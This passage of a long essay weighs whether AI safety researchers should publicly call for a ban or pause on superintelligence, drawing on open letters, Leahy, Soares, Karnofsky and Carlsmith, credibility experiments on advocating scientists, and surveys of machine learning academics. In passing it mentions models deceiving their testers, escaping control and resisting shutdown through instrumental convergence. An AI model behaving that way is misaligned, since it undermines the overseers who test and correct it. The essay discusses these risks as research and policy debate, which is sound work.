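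Some people felt that taking a position on policy required more deliberation than giving an opinion on the facts. The organisers replied that policymakers need clear signals from experts, and that an expert can judge a ban to be better than the present race without choosing its start date. One policymaker had told an organiser that the extinction statement left it unclear whether experts favoured international cooperation, so leaving out the remedy does lose information. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a researcher may know a great deal about how models deceive their testers and nothing about whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre, and she needs to know something about both before she can say that a ban would be better.

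Most of the other complaints were about wording. Critics said that a term was ambiguous, that the text left out their main concern, or that it seemed to ask for a permanent ban with no way to lift it. The organisers replied that no sentence acceptable to hundreds of people will be anyone's favourite, and that signatories can publish their caveats elsewhere. That is a good answer to someone who merely prefers her own phrasing, and the organisers conceded that a person whose views the text misstated was right not to sign. On permanence, they argued that any law can be repealed and that a ban would end once scientists and the public turned against it. This is true, but they also admitted that a ban might last too long. A few words about when to lift it, like those in the Superintelligence Statement, would have addressed the worry better.

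One reader told the organisers that they should have found out what researchers would be willing to sign before writing anything. If that is right, some of the people who declined did so because the wording didn't match their convictions, not because they were hiding what they believed.

### Honesty and trust

A harsher argument is that silence is dishonest. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author, Gabe, wrote that they kept meeting people who thought AI progress should stop but considered a stop infeasible, and so argued for something milder to keep officials taking them seriously. They called this lying because, in their view, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive.

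Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They thought that many safety people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that progress should stop. As a result, they said, people often told them that they held a minority view and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue. In Granovetter's terms, some people would speak only after enough others had, so the quiet sympathisers helped keep them silent.

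Several readers objected that this is not what most people mean by lying. One argued that a campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage but asks for $15 because it might pass is honest as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another asked whether most of the people Leahy and Gabe had in mind wanted a halt, and worried that the accusation would make genuine disagreement look like dishonesty.

The objectors are right about the word, and they are right that a researcher can honestly argue for a second-best policy. She can tell a senator that she would prefer a halt but thinks his bill is the best that can pass, and he will know where she stands. But if she lets him think the bill would be enough to make AI safe, she has misled him, and he may remember it when she comes back in two years to ask for more.

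One of the readers described a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked him about jobs. Altman talked about jobs too. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. Altman runs a company, so his reasons for caution differed from a safety researcher's, and the case does not show that any senator trusted him less afterwards. It is reasonable to predict that people who hide a view will be trusted less later, but Leahy and Gabe supported this prediction mainly with their own frustrating conversations. They also conceded that people who start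 being publicly honest will be worse off personally in the short term.

In September 2025 Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, proposed that people who join a frontier developer to make it safer, and who would prefer a ban to the present race, should say so publicly. Other safety researchers should praise those who do and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't. One person who replied supported a global ban or pause and had said so many times in conversation, but could not remember ever writing it in public, as one would expect if open calls bring private opinions to the surface. An Anthropic employee backed a moratorium lasting decades and reported that saying such things inside the company did not carry much of a penalty. But the post also drew plenty of open disagreement from others who worked at frontier developers, who wrote that they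 opposed a ban or thought it had no political chance.

The rule could undermine its own purpose. If researchers lose their friends' respect by not endorsing a ban, some will endorse one they do not want, and nobody will be able to tell from a list of names what researchers think. This can also produce pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone signs because they believe everyone else sincerely supports the ban.

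### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that candour is both more honest and more effective. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he wrote that people treat extinction as a shameful idea if you seem ashamed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if you present it as an obvious and serious threat. He described a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest warning from the other guests was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that the process could start in as little as three years.

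Soares's main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which is as blunt as its title. Before publication they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People only remotely connected to Soares and Yudkowsky, such as a friend of a friend's father, also responded well. Soares acknowledged that famous people he emailed without an introduction mostly did not reply, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

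He also mentioned that most people who work in AI declined to comment. For a safety researcher worried about her standing in machine learning, their silence matters more than the praise from generals. It might mean that her colleagues dislike such talk, or that they agree with it but are afraid to say so, and the dispute is about which is true. The endorsements are good evidence that national security professionals would listen to a blunt warning, but little evidence of how reviewers and hiring committees would react.

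Soares and a friend who had helped draft California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought it had been too timid to make sense, because asking companies for annual safety reports did not fit a belief that everyone might die. He suspected that politicians noticed the mismatch and concluded that the real aim was to protect big companies from competition. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. The friend later said that the book's endorsements had exceeded expectations, but was still not sure that a bolder bill would have done better, since boldness that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

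Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think the real problem is, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. In the discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he said it is cowardly to talk only about terrorists making bioweapons if you think superintelligence is the main danger, or to tell people to pay attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" if you consider the risk substantial. He said a company employee is at least speaking courageously if she says that all AI companies should shut down, and that she is building AI anyway because she would do it better than the next person. A reader warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener may conclude that you think he is an idiot or that you are an ideologue. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their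 listeners already believe.

Another reader disagreed with Soares about much, including how likely extinction is, but agreed that people who voice their concerns should do so without shame. This reader believed that there is a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it. A researcher who expects alignment research to succeed in time, or who doesn't know whether a ban would work, can therefore follow Soares's advice without calling for a halt.

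### Promises to stop together

Employees of frontier developers have the most to lose by speaking out alone, though some have done so, including Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in September 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published earlier that year, proposes a way for them to commit together. Each researcher would promise to stop working on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer made the same promise. The draft list of developers was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety work.

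The organisers would first survey employees to find out which version of the promise, if any, they would accept. They would then build a website that checked where each person worked and kept the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, the public would see only a running total for each company, without the company's name. The plan was modelled on biologists' voluntary moratorium on mirror life, research they had pioneered and then judged potentially catastrophic.

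The secrecy cleverly addresses the problem of going first, since nobody outside the project learns who promised until everybody is committed. But requiring N people at every company makes the plan fragile. If N were 100 and six companies had 500 names each, nobody would walk out if a seventh had only 99. Employees of the Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs, and the author asked readers whether a version without them could still be worthwhile.

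The author listed other barriers. Researchers might lose their jobs and damage their reputations, and some could not afford months without pay. Many who work in the United States are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The website would have to verify each person's employer without alerting that employer, and the author knew of no risk-free way to check a work email address. Some researchers would decline because they think their work is harmless or that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers, and others because they doubt a walkout would change anything.

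According to the author, the project would help even if few people promised, because campaigners could cite the low numbers to show that researchers will not restrain themselves and that governments must act. That is optimistic, since an employee who had hoped that half her company shared her fears, and then saw that only three people had promised, might well decide never to raise the subject again. She might be wrong to do so, because colleagues can be worried and still decline to give up several months' salary.

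The plan may also be running out of time. One reader argued that AI progress might come to depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would barely slow it. The author thought the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the researchers' chance to have a major impact might be ending.

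## The view that researchers should state the risk and leave the remedy to others

A researcher who fears AI can say in public how dangerous she thinks it is, as the signatories of the extinction statement did, without joining a campaign for a ban. Politicians and voters would then decide what to do. People who recommend this hope to keep most of the benefit of open calls for a ban or pause, since worried colleagues would still learn that they are not alone. They also hope to avoid most of the harm that Alexander and Amodei describe, because nobody would be asking machine learning researchers to stop work.

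### Where a researcher's expertise ends

Their argument depends on the difference between a claim about risk and a demand for a policy. Someone who studies AI can offer evidence for the claim that "a system much smarter than us might escape our control." Whether governments should prohibit such systems also depends on things that person may know little about, such as whether inspectors could detect violations and what people would lose if AI's benefits came later. And no expert can settle how much danger is acceptable, because that depends on what people value.

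Climate scientists have argued for years about whether they should recommend policies. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain. Some objected to scientists saying what should be done. "We can't get 'should' from 'is'," one said. Others objected to scientists using authority earned in one subject to make claims about another, because a lay audience can't tell where the expertise stops. One thought that scientists who do this lose credibility even on the subjects they know.

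Separating the risk from the remedy offers a safety researcher less protection than it seems to. A warning about human extinction is partly a forecast of how companies, armies and governments will behave with machines that do not exist yet, and catching a model deceiving its testers doesn't make anyone an expert on that. A colleague who dislikes people straying outside their field could therefore object to her warning as well as to a call for a ban. He might also agree that she has no special authority on bans and think no less of her for wanting one. It would take evidence to establish whether colleagues really do think less of researchers who demand a ban than of those who only warn of the risk.

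### Wanting a halt without campaigning for one

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was promoting responsible scaling policies, and people kept asking him whether he favoured a pause. He answered that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. Governments would stop general improvements to AI beyond the best existing models, production of more of the most useful chips, and research into much better algorithms. The pause might last for decades, with small steps forward whenever the next step carried a negligible risk of catastrophe. He estimated a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, if companies built advanced AI soon and in the way they were then building AI.

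But he feared that campaigning for this pause might produce a flawed, partial one. Some countries might pause, only for their researchers to move elsewhere. A government might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips, so AI would advance suddenly when the ban ended. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that they restrained only people who took the danger seriously. He thought an American moratorium passed by legislators with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, but a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

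Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His worries were about the law's effects and had little to do with researchers' standing. He also publicly said which remedy he would choose and was undecided only about whether to campaign for it. He thought at least someone should, and he worried that people would mistake his own inaction for opposition.

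This is a better position than refusing to discuss policy. Leahy and Gabe objected to people who privately wanted a halt while publicly praising scaling policies, but Karnofsky's readers knew he wanted both a halt and scaling policies. He could also keep working with people who thought the danger was remote, because they might still agree to stop if particular warning signs appeared.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, was more supportive of advocacy in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports telling people around the world how urgent and dangerous the situation is, and using moments when the public is more open to restrictions. He thinks a law could reasonably bar a company from taking a potentially catastrophic step until a neutral body has certified that it meets clear safety standards. He is less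 sure about an international halt, because countries would find it hard to check each other's research on algorithms, and a body strong enough to stop everyone might itself become dangerous. He guesses that a halt of a few years could work and that one lasting decades probably could not.

Carlsmith wants advocates to admit these difficulties. He warns that a badly judged effort could provoke a backlash or polarise the issue without making anyone safer. He also disagrees with people who want the safety community to give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. A researcher could follow all of this advice and still call for a specific law.

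### Experiments on scientists who take sides

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment directly relevant to the distinction between warnings and demands. They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. Some biographies described him as a climate scientist and others as a television meteorologist, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post, in which Dr Wilson either reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, gave the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, backed limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, or backed more nuclear power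 plants.

Dr Wilson lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. This counts against the view that naming a policy is what damages credibility, because his call for limits on coal plants was just as specific and caused no noticeable loss. The researchers suspected that the choice of issue mattered more than the act of advocating.

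If so, a safety researcher should worry about how her audience feels about a ban in particular. Much of the public might feel about it as they did about the coal limits. Machine learning professors have more to lose from a ban on superintelligence, so asking them to judge a researcher who calls for one is more like asking coal miners to judge Dr Wilson.

The experiment also tested advocacy under mild conditions. One of the researchers who ran it pointed out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that people can easily ignore a single post, and that Dr Wilson was an older white man who may have had more freedom to advocate than other scientists. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated or not.

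Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested a much more partisan act, a journal's endorsement of a presidential candidate. He recruited 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021 and told half that Nature had endorsed Joe Biden the year before. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. The first drop would take a typical person from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom fifth. Zhang then offered everyone articles about vaccines and new COVID variants. About 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for Nature's article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and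 there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Zhang also measured something close to guilt by association. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. Scientists who had endorsed nobody therefore lost about 15% to 25% as much trust as the journal did. Zhang cautioned that endorsements by less famous journals might not reduce trust in other scientists this way. By the same reasoning, a signature from Hinton may do more than a postdoc's to change how people see other safety researchers.

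Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by Nature very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had made one. If colleagues react in the same way, a researcher who signs a public call for a halt would lose less trust if her department already knew she wanted one than if she had never mentioned it.

Other researchers have since reported similar harm from endorsements. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes three experiments with 6,281 participants. People who read scientific journals' endorsements from the 2020 and 2024 elections reported less trust in science as an institution. In *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), Hyde concludes from such work that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases. A threat of extinction would be a strong candidate for an exception, but only to people who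 already believe the threat is real.

Zhang reconciled his result with Kotcher's by using a scale proposed by Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia. The scale runs from objective findings to statements that depend heavily on the speaker's values, and Donner expected professional risk to rise toward the values end. Telling people how to vote is closer to that end than supporting a policy. But Trump supporters may just have been angry that Nature took the other side in an election. In that case, calling for a ban risks researchers' standing when one party adopts the idea, and a statement signed by both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice should be fairly safe.

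Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that milder political statements also reduce academics' credibility. They asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included posts based on real tweets. People rated strongly Republican academics 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible. They rated moderate Republicans 9% less credible and moderate Democrats 7% less. A second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results. A sample of 135 journalists rated Republicans 33% less credible and Democrats 5% less, though the 5% difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

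In another test, Alabrese and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of economists who only shared research on a politically charged topic. Democrats found the economists more credible when the research suited their politics, and Republicans found them less credible when it didn't suit theirs. So a scientist can lose credibility with part of her audience without demanding anything. A safety researcher who publishes evidence that models deceive their testers may annoy people who want to sell those models, even if she never mentions a law.

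Members of the public may even want more advocacy. Scientific American describes a 2021 survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, most of whom thought climate scientists should become more politically engaged. It also says that scientists supported a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and that the resulting treaty was an enormous success. But that ban did not stop atmospheric scientists from doing their research, whereas a strict ban on superintelligence might stop some machine learning academics from doing theirs.

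### What scientists think of colleagues who advocate

Apart from the small sample of journalists, all of these experiments measured the trust of the general public. None of the investigators asked a reviewer to judge a paper, a professor to choose between job candidates or a company to admit an outside tester. The percentages may not hold for reviewers, who may care less than the public about what a researcher has signed because they can read her methods, or more because the ban would cover their own work.

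The climate scientists in Messling and colleagues' interviews mainly feared losing the trust of their peers, who judge their research and affect their careers. Many of the younger ones wanted to do more advocacy but worried about the risk, and some were willing to wait until they had established their reputations. One interviewee said that young scientists often get penalised for advocacy. Another remembered a senior figure publicly accusing the interviewee's group of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about. Some feared that they would suffer for what other scientists said. The interviews, held in 2018, are good evidence of these fears but weak evidence of how often scientists are punished.

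Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected the public to punish political posts more harshly than it did. The scientists considered it more acceptable to give opinions within one's own expertise than outside it. They expected opinions within it to help a scientist's reputation slightly on balance, and opinions outside it to do slight harm. This is the best support for leaving the remedy to others, provided that colleagues think a ban lies outside a safety researcher's expertise. The survey also gives some reason to discount scientists' fears, since they overestimated the one penalty that anyone had measured. *Controversy matters*, a 2017 study of how controversy affects the credibility of a scientist who advocates, notes that strong feelings on both sides rest more on assumption and anecdote than on evidence.

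### When a warning implies a remedy

One of the climate scientists compared staying silent to a doctor not telling a patient that he has cancer. But a doctor who diagnoses cancer usually also recommends a treatment. If a researcher says that there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that she has no opinion on whether to stop building it, her listeners may reasonably wonder whether she believes the 20%. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about people who oppose restraint while admitting that humanity might need it to survive. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where humanity does need it.

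Still, the size of the risk alone does not imply a ban. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, the value of waiting depends mainly on how quickly the danger falls. Carlsmith extends it to civilisation as a whole. He assumes a roughly 0.1% chance each year that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ruins humanity's future, and that safe superintelligence would remove that risk.

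If a year's halt gives alignment researchers enough time to cut the risk from AI from 20% to 19%, waiting gains about ten times as much safety as it loses. But if research makes no progress and the risk stays at 20%, another year of waiting only adds to the danger, as long as somebody eventually builds superintelligence. That holds even if the risk is 90%. So two researchers can agree on how likely extinction is and still disagree in good faith about a halt.

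Safety researchers are better placed than anyone else to say how much a halt would help alignment research. If they say only that the risk is high, they leave out something politicians need to know. A researcher can say that five more years would help a great deal, or hardly at all, and leave it to others to judge whether governments could enforce a five-year halt. This would be more useful than the extinction statement without being a demand for a halt.

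Saying nothing about policy can also look like taking a side. One climate scientist told Messling and colleagues that people had taken his or her silence as advocacy for the other side. The same could happen to a safety researcher who signed the extinction statement but said nothing about policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it and kept building advanced AI, so colleagues might assume that she approves. She could correct them in one sentence, by saying that she would prefer a halt or that she doesn't know whether one would work. The second answer would satisfy few campaigners, but if it is true she has no reason to withhold it.

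### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute depends on what machine learning academics think. If most of them consider the danger imaginary, a researcher might lose credibility by signing either a warning or a call for a halt. If many are privately worried and would welcome a slower pace, she has less to fear from signing a call for a halt than Alexander supposed. The case for leaving the remedy to others requires that academics respect a warning about extinction but think less of a colleague who wants a ban.

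The case for staying out of policy also depends on whether frontier developers treat researchers who campaign for a halt differently from those who only publish findings. Alexander expected the companies to stop cooperating with people who campaigned against them. If they have kept hiring advocates of a halt and giving them access to models, researchers have had little reason to keep quiet. And if companies also shut out people who only publish embarrassing results, staying out of policy won't protect anyone's access.

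Funders could make up for what a researcher loses elsewhere, or they could add to the loss. Large donors might avoid groups that call for a ban, perhaps to protect their relations with companies and governments. Other donors, who would never have paid for another paper on interpretability, might support those groups because the groups are blunt.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about what led company researchers to speak out in 2026. Supporters of open calls can say that the letters of 2023 and 2025 made it easier. But the employees may have been frightened by what their newest models could do, and might have spoken up without any letters. Alexander's supporters could also claim some credit, since the companies had worried employees only because safety researchers had stayed on good enough terms with them to work there.

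## What machine learning academics think, and what happened to those who signed

Most machine learning academics see real risks in AI, but few rank extinction as their main concern, and they disagree about how fast the field should move. A professor who worries mainly about disinformation might sympathise with a colleague who signs a call for a ban, or he might decide that she has lost her sense of proportion. Several teams have surveyed academics' worries about AI, but they have learned much less about how academics judge colleagues who sign such calls.

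### What worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI since 2020, collected responses between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 of them. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

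The team asked everyone an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. Someone who worries most about hype will probably not warm to a colleague who warns of extinction and demands a ban.

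The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the replies. They put another 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% under disempowerment. One respondent in the last group feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grew more capable, which many safety researchers would call an existential risk. The five categories together come to at most 12%, since the team could count one reply in up to three categories. People whose chief worry resembles that of the signatories were therefore a small minority in 2024, though perhaps a few times larger than 3.4%.

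Knowing a person's main worry also tells you little about their other worries. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but they still buy fire insurance. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers as a record of how researchers saw the risks at the time, not as forecasts.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. It noted that the team had finished the survey before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even so, more respondents opposed than favoured developing AI as quickly as possible. This does not mean they supported a pause, since someone can oppose the fastest possible development and still want it to be fast.

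About half of the respondents (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was inevitable. The team did not define the term, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the doubters to want the fastest possible development, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry (5% versus 1%). A call to ban superintelligence is most relevant to people who expect something like it to exist, so a signatory might find both her strongest supporters and her angriest critics among them. The doubters might just think a ban is pointless.

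Most respondents also thought the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. An academic who resents this might welcome a ban on the companies' largest projects even without fearing extinction. So the resentment over threatened work that Alexander expected to turn AI researchers against safety researchers could be weaker in universities than in companies. On a related question, O'Donovan and colleagues found a difference in that direction, with researchers at firms more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

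These percentages describe only people who chose to answer. Only 7.6% of the people the team emailed started the survey, and the team analysed answers from about 4% of those emailed. Researchers with strong opinions about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply than others.

### What happens when someone asks for a probability

An earlier survey gave a very different impression. In October 2023 AI Impacts, Grace's research group, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, out of about 20,000 invited. It asked them, in more than one wording, how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The share who gave a chance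 above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording, IFLScience reported.

Some people AI Impacts invited to take its survey disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that the questions treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, which hid how uncertain and divided they were.

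These critics are right that the numbers are unreliable. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans failed to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The respondents had probably not worked out a probability before the survey.

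AI Impacts checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part in the survey, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from factors such as seniority or workplace less likely. But the check could not show whether many people who shared Dietterich's objection declined to take part, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not answer.

The London team's question is also slanted, because a respondent who can name only one worry will tend to name something that is already happening, even if she thinks there is a small chance of something far worse. The team was not neutral either, since it used the result to argue against the attention that safety researchers give to "long-term, speculative risks". The two surveys are compatible, because the same professor could put the chance of extinction at 5% and spend more time worrying about fake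 videos, which she sees every week. She would probably listen to a colleague who warned her about extinction, but she might lose patience if the colleague talked about nothing else.

### Concern about catastrophe and doubts about the case for it

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that shows how concern and scepticism coexist. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. He did this some time after June 2024, when one of the texts he used came out. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry.

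Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements he had drawn from objections other AI researchers raised in interviews. About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about.

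Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people overstate the risk. That helps a safety researcher who wants colleagues to respect her experiments. These colleagues would reward her for stating the risk and leaving the remedy to others, but if she also signs a call for a ban, they might take her signature as an example of overstatement.

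Academics agreed much more than safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 3.27, industry respondents 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The survey included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field also belonged, so their average is only a rough guide.

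Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings. Of the academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and 30% had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field's figures for instrumental convergence are inconsistent. He reports in his abstract that 21% of all respondents had heard of it, but his table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. On either figure, most respondents could not have explained one of the main reasons safety researchers give for expecting an advanced system to resist control.

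The respondents who knew least about these concepts were also the least concerned. Field concluded that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic ideas. That may help, but people who find a subject silly also tend not to read about it, so their lack of concern could have come first. Some of the terms he tested are also close to in-group jargon, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. A professor can worry a great deal about AI without having come across that phrase.

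Safety researchers were also less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning concepts, especially the harder ones. If this is true of safety researchers generally, some colleagues may rate them lower as machine learning researchers whether or not they have signed anything. Anyone who found that signatories had less credibility would need to rule out this explanation. Field notes that Vael Gates conducted about 100 interviews with AI researchers in 2022, and that they preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers. So calling for a ban or pause may harm a newcomer's standing more than that of someone with a strong record in the field.

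O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys that show a similar mixture of views. Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's effects, and the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. In the AAAI's survey of 475 people, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But 76% thought simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, and 79% said perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

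A colleague who held those opinions in 2024 has more reason to take a ban on superintelligence seriously now, though he could reasonably have thought it a distraction then. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor, was an abstract and futuristic idea "until recently". He argues that today's systems are good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible, and he uses game theory to analyse whether someone should start the process when a rival faces the same choice. If more academics come to treat that as an ordinary research question, a colleague who answers "don't start" will look less eccentric.

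### Do academics want to slow down?

In August and September 2025, Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that such automation would lead to explosive progress.

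The interviewees agreed much less about what to do. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that developers must not cross. The interviewers chose a small group of prominent people, and Krueger is a well-known advocate of stopping, so the proportions may not hold for the field. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a summary published the following August, Field (2026) reported that the subject still met more scepticism in academia than at the companies but was gaining ground among academics.

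More recent evidence suggests greater support for restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presented this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

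"Slowing or stopping" covers two different positions, so the result is a poor guide to how many academics would support a ban. A majority of 55% could consist of 50% who want to go a little slower and 5% who want to stop, or of 25% and 30%. A researcher who calls for a ban is on the fringe of her field in the first case, but many of her colleagues agree with her in the second. The result also can't be compared with the London team's to measure how far opinion moved after 2024, because the questions were different. It still gives reason to doubt that academics are generally hostile to slowing down.

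*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), published a few months earlier, was less hopeful about agreement. It proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about what the risks are and how best to deal with each one, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. That prediction could be right even if most researchers want to slow down, since they could still disagree about what the dangers are and who should slow down.

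### Agreement is not respect

Suppose 60% of a department would like AI progress to slow down, and one of its members signs the Superintelligence Statement. Some of the 60% may admire her for it. Others may share her concern but wish she hadn't signed, because they think she asked for the wrong thing, asked in the wrong way, or made people like them look foolish.

Conversely, a professor who thinks a ban would be a disaster may trust the signatory's experiments as much as ever, because he has read her papers and knows how careful she is. None of the surveys would detect either reaction, because respondents answered questions about AI, not about one another.

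A few extra survey questions could test whether academics object more to calls for a ban on superintelligence than to warnings about extinction. Respondents would rate job applicants who were identical except that one had signed a call for a ban and the other had signed only the extinction statement.

The language that senior people use is a weak clue about stigma. Field observed that online debate about existential risk had started to become tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist". Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, the field's main society, applied the label "doomer" to a set of survey questions. He was criticising a method, and neither example involves someone losing a job or an invitation. But a PhD student who hears someone of his standing use the word that way might well conclude that she should keep her views to herself.

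There is some published evidence in the other direction. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues appears in proceedings hosted on the AAAI's website, so at least one group of academic editors or reviewers considered a detailed plan for a halt worth publishing. We can't tell from one accepted paper how many others were rejected, or whether reviewers at a purely technical conference would have been as open to it.

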